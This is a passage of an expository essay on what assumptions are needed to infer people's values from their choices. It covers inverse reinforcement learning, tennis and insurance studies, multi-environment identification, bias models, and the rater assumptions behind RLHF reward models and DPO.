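Sometimes outside data can replace part of the assumption. In medicine, records from patients under standard care may show the average outcome in each condition, which can serve as g(s). This anchor is only as good as the outcome measure. If the records contain only survival, for example, they leave out pain.

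### Beliefs that match the facts

The calculation also assumed rational expectations, meaning that the person's own probability for each next state equals the true one, p(s′|s, a). Some newer methods learn directly from recorded sequences of events and never estimate p explicitly, which makes the assumption easy to overlook, but Rawat and Rust stress that these methods still make it.

If people's rewards are unknown, their choices can't refute the assumption that their beliefs are accurate, because wrong beliefs can produce the same behaviour as different rewards. The assumption becomes testable once the rewards are known, as they plausibly are in the study of professional tennis players, which took winning the game as the goal.

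That study, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), examines how players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. A server has to judge how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely they are to win the rally if it does. These probabilities can depend on the score and on the directions of the last two first serves, which gives 324 situations. The researchers estimated the true probabilities from records of professional matches and found that most top players could win more games by aiming differently. For instance, Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic didn't adapt.

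To find out why the players fell short, the researchers inferred the beliefs that would make the players' serves sensible. They compared three assumptions about whether servers maximise their chance of winning the current serve, the current point or the whole game. Assuming that servers think only about the current point usually gave the best fit. The players' choices were close to optimal given the inferred beliefs, but those beliefs differed from the true probabilities. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute most of the loss to wrong beliefs rather than an inability to optimise.

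Few people would dispute that a professional wants to win, so the assumed reward is more believable than almost any we could assume for an evening at home. But the conclusion still depends on that assumption. If a player avoids some serves to spare a sore shoulder, the method will record this as a false belief about how well those serves work. The analysts also had to infer how far ahead the players look. That may matter less than it seems. Anderson and colleagues note earlier work proving that maximising the chance of winning each point also maximises the chance of winning the game, provided that winning a point is always better than losing it.

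### Patience

Researchers often just assume a value for the discount factor, such as 0.95. In the example, with sleeping anchored at 0, every discount factor γ has exactly one pair of rewards for staying up that fits the behaviour:

0.470γ when rested and 0.470γ − 1.386 when tired.

A γ of 0.5 gives 0.235 and −1.151, and a γ of 0.9 gives 0.423 and −0.963. Every value of γ fits the choices perfectly, so the choices can't rule any of them out.

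Abbring and Daljord study a way to learn the discount factor instead. The analyst needs something that changes what the person can expect later but not their reward now. Formally, an *exclusion restriction* requires some action's reward to be the same in two states that lead to different futures.

Suppose that on a few rested evenings the person knows they can sleep in the next morning, so a late night won't leave them tired. These evenings are too rare to affect their other plans. If a late night is equally pleasant on these evenings and on ordinary ones, any difference in behaviour comes from concern about tomorrow. The log odds of staying up are 0 on ordinary rested evenings and γ × [V(rested) − V(tired)] on the special ones. Sleeping has the same reward and the same consequence in both states, so V(rested) − V(tired) = ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = 0.470, whatever γ is. If the person stays up on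 56% of the special evenings, the log odds are 0.235 and γ = 0.235/0.470 = 0.5.

Data can refute this restriction. If the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, the model predicts that the person will stay up on between 50% and 62% of the special evenings. If they stayed up on 70%, γ would have to be 1.8, so the analyst would have to give up the exclusion restriction or some other part of the model. A figure within the range doesn't prove the restriction true. For example, if thinking about the alarm clock makes ordinary late nights less enjoyable, the analyst will mistake that displeasure for patience.

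An exclusion restriction doesn't always give a single discount factor. Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states and two actions in which both 0.34 and 0.95 fit. The same response can come from someone who cares little about a large difference in their future or from someone who cares a lot about a small one. Abbring and Daljord prove that, apart from values very close to 1, only finitely many values fit, provided the restriction has any bearing on the discount factor. The answer is unique if taking the reference action once erases the effects of the previous choice, as a night's sleep does here.

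One real case is a US drug insurance scheme in which patients paid 25% of their drug costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then 100% until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future will change their spending only after crossing the first threshold, but one who looks ahead will cut back as they approach it. The restriction is that a given drug is worth the same to the patient however much they have already spent. That seems plausible, although a patient who has spent more may also be sicker.

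People with a present bias discount a future reward once for not being immediate and again for each period of delay, so the analyst has two discount factors to estimate. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

### The shape of the noise and the form of the reward

Soft choice also assumes a *known shock distribution*, meaning that a person's passing inclinations are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with a scale of 1. The scale only sets the unit of reward, but the shape is a real assumption about people, and Magnac and Thesmar showed that choices can't reveal it.

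In the example, replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise of the same variance changes little. The rewards for staying up become 0.261 and −1.266, and the prediction with the pill is still 56%. But Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that if the noise can have almost any distribution, every discount factor fits the data, even if the analyst knows the mathematical form of the reward.

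With a *parametric reward*, the analyst writes r(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + θ₂f₂(s, a) + …, with known features f and fewer weights θ than there are rewards. The analyst thereby assumes that nothing else about the situation matters to the person. If the form rules out some behaviour, data can refute it. Suppose the person gets θ₁ from any late night and θ₂ from any evening when they are tired. Staying up then adds θ₁ whether they are rested or tired. Its consequences are also the same in both states, so they should stay up equally often in each. The observed rates of 50% and 20% refute this form.

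Other forms fit perfectly but are wrong. Suppose only staying up when rested and sleeping when tired have nonzero rewards. This form sounds reasonable and has two weights, like the original. The weights that fit are −0.916 and 2.303, which would mean the person dislikes late nights when rested and enjoys early nights when tired. This form predicts that they would stay up on 29% of evenings with the pill, while the original rewards, which fit equally well, predict 56%.

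### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another assumption is that people care about the situation they are in and not about what they do in it, so that r(s, a) = r(s). Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine relied on it in *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, or AIRL, which they published in 2018. AIRL trains two programs against each other. One program imitates the expert, and the other, called the discriminator, tries to tell the imitator's behaviour from the expert's. The discriminator gives each step from state s to state s′ a score of the form

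g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is meant to learn the reward, and h to absorb any potential-based shaping. Once the imitator is perfect and the discriminator can only guess, the score equals ln π(a|s). Kang points out that this is the logarithm of the expert's choice probability, which economists can estimate directly. Splitting the score correctly into g and h takes further assumptions.

In our example, no state-only reward fits the observed choices, again because late nights have the same consequences in both states. Suppose instead that a neighbour stays up on 20% of all evenings, whether rested or tired. If the reward depends only on the state, the neighbour's only reason to go to bed is the effect on tomorrow. The log odds of −1.386 equal 0.5 × [V(tired) − V(rested)], so V(rested) is 2.773 higher than V(tired). The two values differ only because of tonight's reward, so r(rested)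 − r(tired) is also 2.773. The reward is therefore unique, apart from a constant added to both states.

An analyst who instead anchors sleeping at 0 concludes that the neighbour dislikes late nights by 1.386 and doesn't mind being tired. Both accounts fit the neighbour's behaviour perfectly. With the pill, the state-only reward predicts that the neighbour stays up on 50% of evenings, and the anchored reward predicts 20%. So even if data can refute an assumption, the assumption may be wrong when the data happen to fit it.

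Kang shows that AIRL's guarantee needs more than a state-only reward. Each action's outcome must also be certain. If a late night only sometimes leads to tiredness, the score depends on how the person wakes up but ln π(a|s) doesn't, so the two can't always be equal. The possible moves must also link all the states. In the example, a rested person can reach either state, so any error in h must be the same in both. If the states fell into separate groups, each group could have its own error. Finally, training must reach the point where the discriminator can only guess.

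These conditions suit some robots better than people. In an experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, Fu and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk and then disabled two of its legs. A robot trained by an earlier adversarial method failed completely, but one trained with AIRL's reward developed a crawling gait. A walking robot's goal plausibly depends only on where it gets to, but a reader deciding whether to pay for the next chapter of a story cares about the action itself, because it costs money.

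Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang therefore combined AIRL with an anchor in a study of serial fiction. Their data, according to *Selected Abstracts*, cover 15 months of reading and payments on one platform. At each chapter, readers can leave the story for good. The researchers gave leaving a reward of 0 and the state after it a value of 0. This makes the value of being at a chapter easy to calculate, since the anchor equation reduces to

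V(s) = −ln π(leave|s).

Suppose readers can only read on or leave, 10% leave at one chapter and 20% at the next, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of the second chapter is then −ln 0.2 = 1.609. At the first chapter, the log odds of reading on are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. The discounted value of the second chapter accounts for 0.9 × 1.609 = 1.448 of this, and the remaining 0.749 is the immediate reward for reading on.

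Lee and colleagues found that most of the reading came from two groups, one that tended to pay for chapters and one that tended to wait until they were free. They used the estimated rewards to predict the effects of other pricing rules, and concluded that giving readers some free access could lead them to buy more later.

The exit anchor is more credible than most because someone who has left the story gets nothing more from it, whichever chapter they left at. But if leaving at a cliffhanger is frustrating, the reward for leaving there is below 0, and the model will overestimate the value of being at that chapter. Rawat and Rust report that the model, estimated on a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour changed in a field experiment. That is good evidence that the assumptions, taken together, work for the change the experiment made, but the test could have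 missed an error in the exit reward that didn't affect the prediction.

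## Collecting data that tell values from mistakes

An analyst can try to measure a missing number instead of assuming it. For the person who sleeps or stays up, the pill that prevents tiredness allows this measurement. With the pill, both actions lead to a rested evening, so the log odds of staying up when rested equal the immediate advantage of staying up over sleeping. If the person stays up on 56% of these evenings, that advantage is 0.235. Without the pill the log odds were 0, so half the difference between V(rested) and V(tired) must have cancelled the advantage, which makes the difference 0.470. Once we know this difference, the two original percentages determine all four rewards, apart from a constant added to each.

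This calculation needs no anchor action, and it can test whether one is valid. Here it shows that sleeping has the same reward in both states, which the analyst previously had to assume. If the person had stayed up on 32% of evenings with the pill, the same steps would have shown that the reward for sleeping is 2 higher when they are tired.

Using the new data requires further assumptions. The pill must change only the consequences of a late night, not the pleasure, the person must know that the pill works, and soft choice must describe the person's choices both with and without it.

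### Several environments

Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose we observe soft choosers with the same rewards in two environments, or with two different discount factors, and the two cases differ enough. Then either exactly one reward function, up to an added constant, fits both policies, or none does. Because the second outcome is possible, we can test the assumption of soft choice, which we can never do in a single environment. In the example, the rewards inferred from rested evenings predict that someone who takes the pill on a tired evening will stay up 24% of the time. If that person stayed up 40% of the time, some part of the model would be wrong.

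*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity about a perfect optimiser's rewards into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, covers the scale of the rewards, a constant added to all of them, and the possibility that every reward is zero. *Experimental* ambiguity remains only because nobody has yet observed the optimiser in the right environment.

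They show how an experimenter with complete control over the environment could remove the experimental part. In their model each state has a reward, and the experimenter first pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. In every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise, and searches for the α that makes the agent indifferent. If that α is 0.3, the state's reward is 70% of the way from worst to best. The experimenter can run these searches for all states at once, so about 20 experiments would be enough to measure the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01.

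Nobody has that much control over a person's life. Amin and Singh also studied a more limited experimenter, who can only build walls in a maze. The simulated agent received a reward of 10 for reaching one square, 1 for reaching any of five others and nothing elsewhere. When the learner observed the agent in only one maze, even the best of many methods misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, worked much better.

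Soft choosers need fewer environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that an analyst can check before collecting any choice data. For each state and action, the rewards inferred from the two environments must be equal, which gives one linear equation. The unknowns are the values of the states in both environments. The rewards are identified up to a constant exactly when the number of independent equations is one less than the number of unknowns. The pill example has four unknowns and three independent equations, so it meets the condition.

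Some features of the world make it impossible to fully identify a person's values, however many environments we observe. For example, a person may enjoy rainy evenings more than dry ones, whatever they do with them. Since they can't affect the weather, this preference never changes their choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with any variable that evolves on its own. Such variables are common in economics.

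This ambiguity is often harmless for prediction. Rolland and colleagues show that data from two environments are enough to find the best policy in a third if watching someone in the third would not narrow down the rewards any further. One of their tests used a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Identifying the rewards would have required 799 independent equations. The two environments supplied only 552, but that was enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third, where the shocks to productivity were at least 15 times as large. In another test, agents moved around a grid while a random wind pushed them off course. After observing agents under four different wind patterns, the learner could find the best policy for any other pattern. But anyone who wants to know how good the person's life is still needs to know whether the person's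 rewards include a bonus for rain.

Cao and colleagues note that small differences between environments also make rewards hard to identify from finite data. The pill that works on only one night in a hundred identifies the rewards as well as the reliable pill does in principle. But the original rewards and the ones shaped with Φ(tired) = 2 then give predictions that differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so the analyst would need about 160,000 rested evenings, or more than 400 years, to distinguish them with reasonable confidence. With the reliable pill, a few weeks would be enough.

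### Several people

Data from people who want the same things but differ in patience can replace data from a second environment. Suppose a friend has the same rewards as the person in the example but a discount factor of 0.9. The friend gives more weight to the next day's tiredness, so they stay up on 46% of rested evenings and 18% of tired ones. If the analyst knows both discount factors, 0.5 and 0.9, the two policies together determine the rewards up to a constant.

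Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study the case where the analyst doesn't know the discount factors. In the example, any two different discount factors will fit, and each pair gives different rewards.

| Assumed discount factor of the person | Assumed discount factor of the friend | Predicted evenings up with the pill |
|---|---|---|
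| 0.5 | 0.9 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 41% |

In the last row the analyst has even mistaken the impatient person for the patient one, and the model still reproduces all four percentages.

Yao and colleagues found the same problem in one of their simulated tasks. With two experts, every pair of discount factors tested had a reward function that fitted perfectly, and about 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors had a reward function that fitted, both in this task and in the other two. A third person adds one unknown, their discount factor, so they help if they supply more than one new piece of information. In the sleep example a third person wouldn't help, because late nights have the same consequences in both states. Each new person's two percentages therefore contain only one new piece of information, which merely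 offsets the unknown discount factor they add.

The assumption that everyone has the same rewards is plausible for doctors who all want their patients to recover but differ in how soon they take them off a ventilator. It is much less plausible for people choosing how to spend an evening. If the friend enjoys late nights less, the analyst may mistake this for patience.

### Why the planner must be known

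All these results assume soft choice or perfect optimisation. As we saw, observing more environments doesn't rule out the mirror person. Observing more people doesn't either, because the friend also has a mirror image who behaves identically.

More ordinary errors can survive too. The pill doesn't change the behaviour of the person who believes they will be rested tomorrow whatever they do. An analyst who assumes accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.5 will conclude that this person doesn't mind being tired, because going to bed when tired gives them an extra pleasure of 0.470. That explanation fits their choices exactly, with and without the pill. The analyst has mistaken a false belief for a preference, and observing the person in the second environment has only made this wrong conclusion look more certain.

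Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow their idealised model. Their results also hold for a wider class of planners that replace the entropy bonus with other formulas, but the analyst still has to know which formula is right.

### Tasks with known goals

If we already know what someone wants in a task, we can learn about their planner from what they do. Suppose a person plays a card game for points, and one card is worth 1 more than another on their reward scale. Soft choice predicts that they will pick the better card 73% of the time, while the mirror planner predicts 27%. A few dozen rounds would show which of the two planners they use in the game.

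*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on simulated agents. The agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, overestimated or underestimated how likely their moves were to succeed, or gave in to temptation because they discounted hyperbolically. Each type also had a version that chose actions at random, with better actions more likely.

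The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning, using 7,000 examples of the agent's behaviour together with the true rewards. They then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the agent's behaviour in 1,000 other grids. They scored the result by calculating how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

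This method scored 89.5% on average across all twelve agents. The same network scored 67.0% when trained to imitate a perfect planner instead, and 79.7% when trained to imitate a randomly varying one. Learning the biases therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones.

But the neural network was only an approximate planner. For the perfectly rational agent, it scored 86.9%, while an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation is much larger than the gain from learning the biases, but in their detailed results, approximation was the larger problem only when the exact algorithm's assumptions were nearly right. For the six agents without random variation, the exact algorithm averaged about 96% and the learned planner 87%. For the six with random variation, the exact algorithm, which did not allow for it, fell to 48%, while the learned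 planner reached 92%.

The researchers also tried doing without known rewards. They started the network as a nearly perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. This scored 86.4%, while the same procedure without that starting point scored 2.6%. Yet this second version was better at predicting the agents' actions. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the rational agent's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-rationality. This illustrates in practice Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone puts no restriction on the rewards. The assumption of near-rationality made the inferred rewards useful, but a researcher who selected models by predictive accuracy would have rejected it.

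Tasks with known goals help us tell values from mistakes only if people make the same mistakes in tasks where their goals are unknown. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks. We can partly test it by learning someone's planner in one task with a known goal and using it to predict their behaviour in another such task. But we can't test whether the planner carries over to a task where the goal is unknown. Someone might use soft choice in card games and the mirror planner at bedtime, and their evenings would look the same as the original person's. To check, we would need to know what they want from their evenings, which is what we are trying to find out.

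The "known" goal is also an assumption. A volunteer in an experiment may care less about the points than about finishing early or impressing the researcher. If so, the analyst will mistake sensible behaviour for a bias and then correct for that bias in other settings.

### Explicit models of mistakes

Psychologists know of many systematic errors, so an analyst can write some of them into the planner and infer from a person's behaviour which ones the person makes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They assigned prior probabilities to a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness in choices, and used Bayes's rule to infer them together.

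Their main example is someone who sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a doughnut gives a pleasure of 10 and then a discomfort of 10 one step later, while a meal at the café gives a benefit of 10 one step after arrival. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, as in the gym example. The doughnut shop is three steps away and the café four. At the start, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 and the café 10/6 = 1.67, so the person heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5 and the café only 10/3 = 3.33, so a naive person goes in. A sophisticated person would take another route, even if it added three steps, because at the start the café would still be worth 10/9 = 1.11, compared with 0.5 for the doughnut.

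Someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have gone straight to a nearer branch of the same shop, and someone who consistently preferred the café would have walked past. Evans and colleagues' model therefore infers that the person either plans naively or makes choices with a lot of random variation. In another test, the person chose doughnuts twice and once took the long way round to the café. A model that left out temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts, while the model that included it gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café.

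The researchers tested these inferences by asking people to explain the same behaviour. When 120 participants were told that the walker knew the area and had previously chosen the café, they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for the doughnut. Participants who weren't told this more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer branch or liked the second one better. The model's three most probable explanations matched theirs. For the three occasions together, 54% of 50 participants thought the walker preferred the café, which the researchers present as agreement with the model. But the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split.

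Agreement with human judges doesn't show that the answer is correct, because the judges were shown the same few walks the model was given and supplied their own ideas of what counts as temptation. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work. But the comparison does show that a short list of biases can reproduce some of the normative assumptions people use to interpret one another.

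With a good list of biases, mistakes can even be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an optimist takes a risk to reach the larger of two rewards and so reveals which one is larger, while a rational person would avoid the risk whichever was larger. But the analyst can find only the biases on the list. If the walker went into the doughnut shop to meet a friend, and the list contains only temptation and ignorance, the model will attribute the visit to one of those two.

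### Wishes, regret and response times

Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets smoking. A model that predicts every cigarette may still miss what this person values. The obvious remedy is to ask people what they want, or whether they are glad they acted as they did.

Suppose the person in the sleep example stays up on 20% of tired evenings and regrets three quarters of those nights the next day. If we treat the regretted nights as mistakes and the rest of their behaviour as soft choice, they should have stayed up on only 5% of tired evenings. With the reward for sleeping fixed at 0, the reward for staying up when tired falls from −1.151 to −2.62.

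This assumes that the person is a better judge the next morning than they were the night before. By then the pleasure has ended but they are still tired, so they may underrate the pleasure. Someone may also say they want to quit smoking because others expect them to say it. Statements and regrets are also behaviour, and an analyst who uses them to correct someone's choices has decided that what people say should count for more than what they do. That is often reasonable, but it is a normative assumption.

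Response times have a narrower use, which is to help show how strong a preference is. A single choice of apples over oranges doesn't show this, but people often decide faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses this to train models of what people prefer. Because some people are faster than others and some questions take longer to read, the method compares times only within groups of similar cases, such as one person's answers. Within each group, it ranks the choices from fastest to slowest and trains the model to assign a larger difference in reward between the two options when the choice was faster.

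In tests with artificial data, the method needed only 61–83% as many comparisons to match a standard method that ignores response times. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the times at random, so it came from the times. However, they had simulated the data so that stronger preferences produced faster responses. The tests therefore show that the method can use this pattern when it exists, but not how well real response times reveal the strength of a preference.

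Even perfectly measured response times wouldn't reveal the sign of the rewards, because the mirror person would choose the worse option fastest when the difference was large. Habit is a more realistic problem. Someone who goes to bed at eleven without thinking decides very quickly, so the method will infer a strong preference for sleep.

### Choices made under good conditions

When choices conflict, we might also trust some more than others. In economics, Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond revealed preference* (2009) develops a cautious version of this idea. It defines an option x as *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, this relation has no cycles, so it can serve as a standard of what is better for the person. It settles the most comparisons of any standard that never overrules a choice. In *Behavioral Welfare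 Economics*, Bernheim recommends this approach because it needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying goals.

However, the relation often fails to rank two options. In both states, the person in the example sometimes sleeps and sometimes stays up, so neither option is unambiguously chosen. For someone whose choices vary as soft choice predicts, no option is unambiguously chosen over any other.

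Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements, such as setting aside choices made under suspect conditions. Suppose someone always chooses an early bedtime when they commit to one at noon, but always stays up when they decide at eleven at night. Together, these choices don't show which option is better for the person. If we discard the late-night choices because tiredness and temptation affected them, going to bed early is better. If we discard the noon choices because it is hard to imagine at noon how much fun the evening will be, staying up is better. The same evidence supports either conclusion, depending on which conditions we consider suspect.

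Critics argue that this decision is itself a normative assumption. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* compares several ways of inferring what is good for people from their behaviour, and finds that they differ mainly in whether they start from the principle that what is good for a person doesn't depend on the context of the choice, or the principle that the person's own choices are authoritative. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object more generally to treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes. They argue that this presupposes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences we could recover by removing the shell. Defenders reply that they can correct mistakes without believing in such an agent.

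Whoever is right about the inner agent, some conditions are easier to call suspect than others. If someone orders a coffee they wrongly believe is decaffeinated, few people would count the order as evidence that they want caffeine. We can check this factual error without first deciding what is good for them. The choice at eleven at night is harder to judge, because the person may know all the relevant facts and still disagree with their noon self about what matters. Setting aside only choices based on factual errors requires a weaker assumption but leaves more conflicts unresolved.

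| Data | Ambiguity removed | Assumption added |
|---|---|---|
| One person in several environments | Potential shaping | Rewards stay the same, the planner is known, and the person understands each environment |
| Several people with different patience | Potential shaping, and in some environments the discount factors | Everyone has the same rewards and, apart from patience, the same known planner |
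| Tasks with known goals | The planner, including the sign of the rewards | The goal really is known, and mistakes carry over to other tasks |
| Behaviour interpreted with a list of biases | Some of the uncertainty about which listed bias is at work | The list contains the person's actual biases |
| Stated wishes and regret | Which of their own choices the person rejects | What people say has more authority than what they do |
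| Response times | The strength of a preference, but not its sign | Within a group of similar cases, faster choices reflect stronger preferences |
| Choices under good conditions | Some conflicts between choices | The analyst knows which conditions are good |

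## Checking what preference comparisons assume about each rater

Chatbot developers collect more direct data by showing a rater two answers to the same request and asking which is better. The rater's choice is still behaviour, so inferring a reward function from it still requires a planner. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. This is soft choice between two options, with no later steps to plan for.

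### How comparisons train a language model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the typical procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developers fit a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, to the raters' choices. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons are most useful for qualities such as tone, politeness and harmlessness, for which nobody can write down a single correct answer.

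The last stage looks for the policy π that maximises

expected score − λ × (distance of π from π₀),

where π₀ is the model from the first stage. The penalty limits how far the language model can exploit errors in the scores. The best policy for a prompt x gives each answer y the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = λ ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + λ ln Z(x). Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this fact to skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. It makes the same assumptions about the rater.

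Some methods replace the human rater. Rawat describes Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which developers write a short list of principles and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. Comparisons generated by the model then replace human judgements about harmfulness. In a related method, an existing language model labels the pairs. Both methods still fit preferences to comparisons, so the same audit applies, but they recover the values of the labelling model and its principles. Liu and colleagues also cover training on verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the result, such as the answer to a maths problem with a known solution. This training doesn't require inferring a rater's values, but someone still has to choose the goal.

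### What the comparisons identify

Let τ be the level of noise in the rater's judgements. The Bradley–Terry model is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)/τ)),

which we can rearrange to

r_A − r_B = τ × ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose a rater prefers A to B 73% of the time, so that the log odds are about 1. A is then better by 1 if the rater's noise level, τ, is 1, and better by 2 if τ is 2. Both accounts fit the choices equally well, however many times the rater repeats the comparison. Researchers usually set τ to 1, which means they measure every reward in units of the rater's noise.

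The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Differences also add up along chains of comparisons. If the rater prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, A is 2 better than C at a noise level of 1, even if the rater never compared them. But if the rater compares D and E only with each other, we can't learn whether D is better than A, however many answers we collect.

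Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's rewards have their own unknown constant. Rawat works through an example where a machine's owner can keep or replace its engine, and the mileage corresponds to the prompt.

| Mileage | Action | True reward | Reward recovered by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
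| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

At each mileage, DPO recovers the correct difference in reward between keeping and replacing the engine (1.5 and 0.7). However, the recovered rewards wrongly rank keeping an old engine above keeping a new one. This error does not affect a chatbot that only chooses among answers to a given prompt, but it could mislead an agent that uses the rewards to decide which situation to aim for. A reward model scores answers to all prompts on one scale, but how those scores compare across prompts depends on how the network generalises, not on anything a rater said.

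A wrong noise level is partly harmless too, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the final policy as halving λ, which developers tune anyway. But tuning λ can't correct for noise that varies by topic. Suppose a rater compares two jokes and two medical answers, and the better option in each pair is better by 2, but the rater's noise is 1 for jokes and 2 for medicine. The rater picks the better joke 88% of the time and the better medical answer 73% of the time, so a method that assumes a noise level of 1 infers a difference of 2 for jokes but only 1 for medicine. If λ is 1 and the original model was equally likely to give either option in each pair, the trained model will give the better option at the same rates as the rater picked it.

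### Two ratings that fix the scale

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, propose a repair. In their model, the rater's impression of each answer varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with a mean r and standard deviation s specific to that answer. Comparisons alone cannot fully determine r and s, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, changes no choice.

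They therefore also ask of each answer whether it passes a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂, which we might call "acceptable" and "excellent". If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal scale that correspond to the two pass rates, then r − t₁ = s z₁ and r − t₂ = s z₂. Subtracting gives

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s z₁.

Let the thresholds be 0 and 2. If the rater calls an answer at least acceptable 84% of the time and excellent 16% of the time, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so the answer's mean and standard deviation are both 1. For another answer, the rates are 69% and 31%, so z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5. Its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2.

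Like an anchor action, the thresholds add an assumption. They require "acceptable" and "excellent" to mean the same thing for every answer. A rater who is stricter about medical answers than about jokes violates this assumption. The numbers 0 and 2 are also a convention, so the method measures rewards in units of the gap between the two standards.

Fang and colleagues report that their method produces better reward models and policies than other methods on four datasets in which preferences diverge. But they took the threshold labels from other reward models and from language model judges. Each answer received one score, either above or below a threshold. The improvement is evidence that the extra labels help training, but not that human raters apply two fixed standards.

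### Errors that shrink as differences grow

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a rater's error rate falls in a specific way as the difference in value between the options grows. At a noise level of 1, the rater picks the worse option 27% of the time if the difference is 1, 12% if it is 2 and 0.7% if it is 5. Inattention breaks this relation, because a rater who clicks at random on one comparison in ten will pick the worse option at least 5% of the time, however bad it is. The method then estimates a difference of 5 as 2.8 and a difference of 1 as 0.9. It therefore underestimates how bad a disastrous answer is, which matters most when the system has to weigh a small chance of disaster against a modest gain.

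We can test the relation because it implies that log odds add. If the rater prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. The snack choices that Si reanalysed fail this test, since the model predicts 88% and the observed rate was 61%, but they came from many people, whose tastes may differ. To test a single rater, the developer has to give the same person the same pairs several times, preferably far enough apart that they don't remember their answers.

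A rater who never makes errors creates the opposite problem. Suppose they always prefer a good outcome to a mediocre one and a mediocre one to a catastrophe. If the good outcome has a reward of 1 and the mediocre one 0, the catastrophe's reward could be −5 or −20. A gamble with a 90% chance of the good outcome and a 10% chance of the catastrophe is then worth 0.4 or −1.1, so it is better than the mediocre outcome under the first reward function and worse under the second.

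Additional data on the strength of preferences can help in both cases. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose method uses response times, note that under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of comparisons by strength determines the rewards up to a choice of zero and unit. This result doesn't require the errors to follow a logistic curve.

### Other options and forced choices

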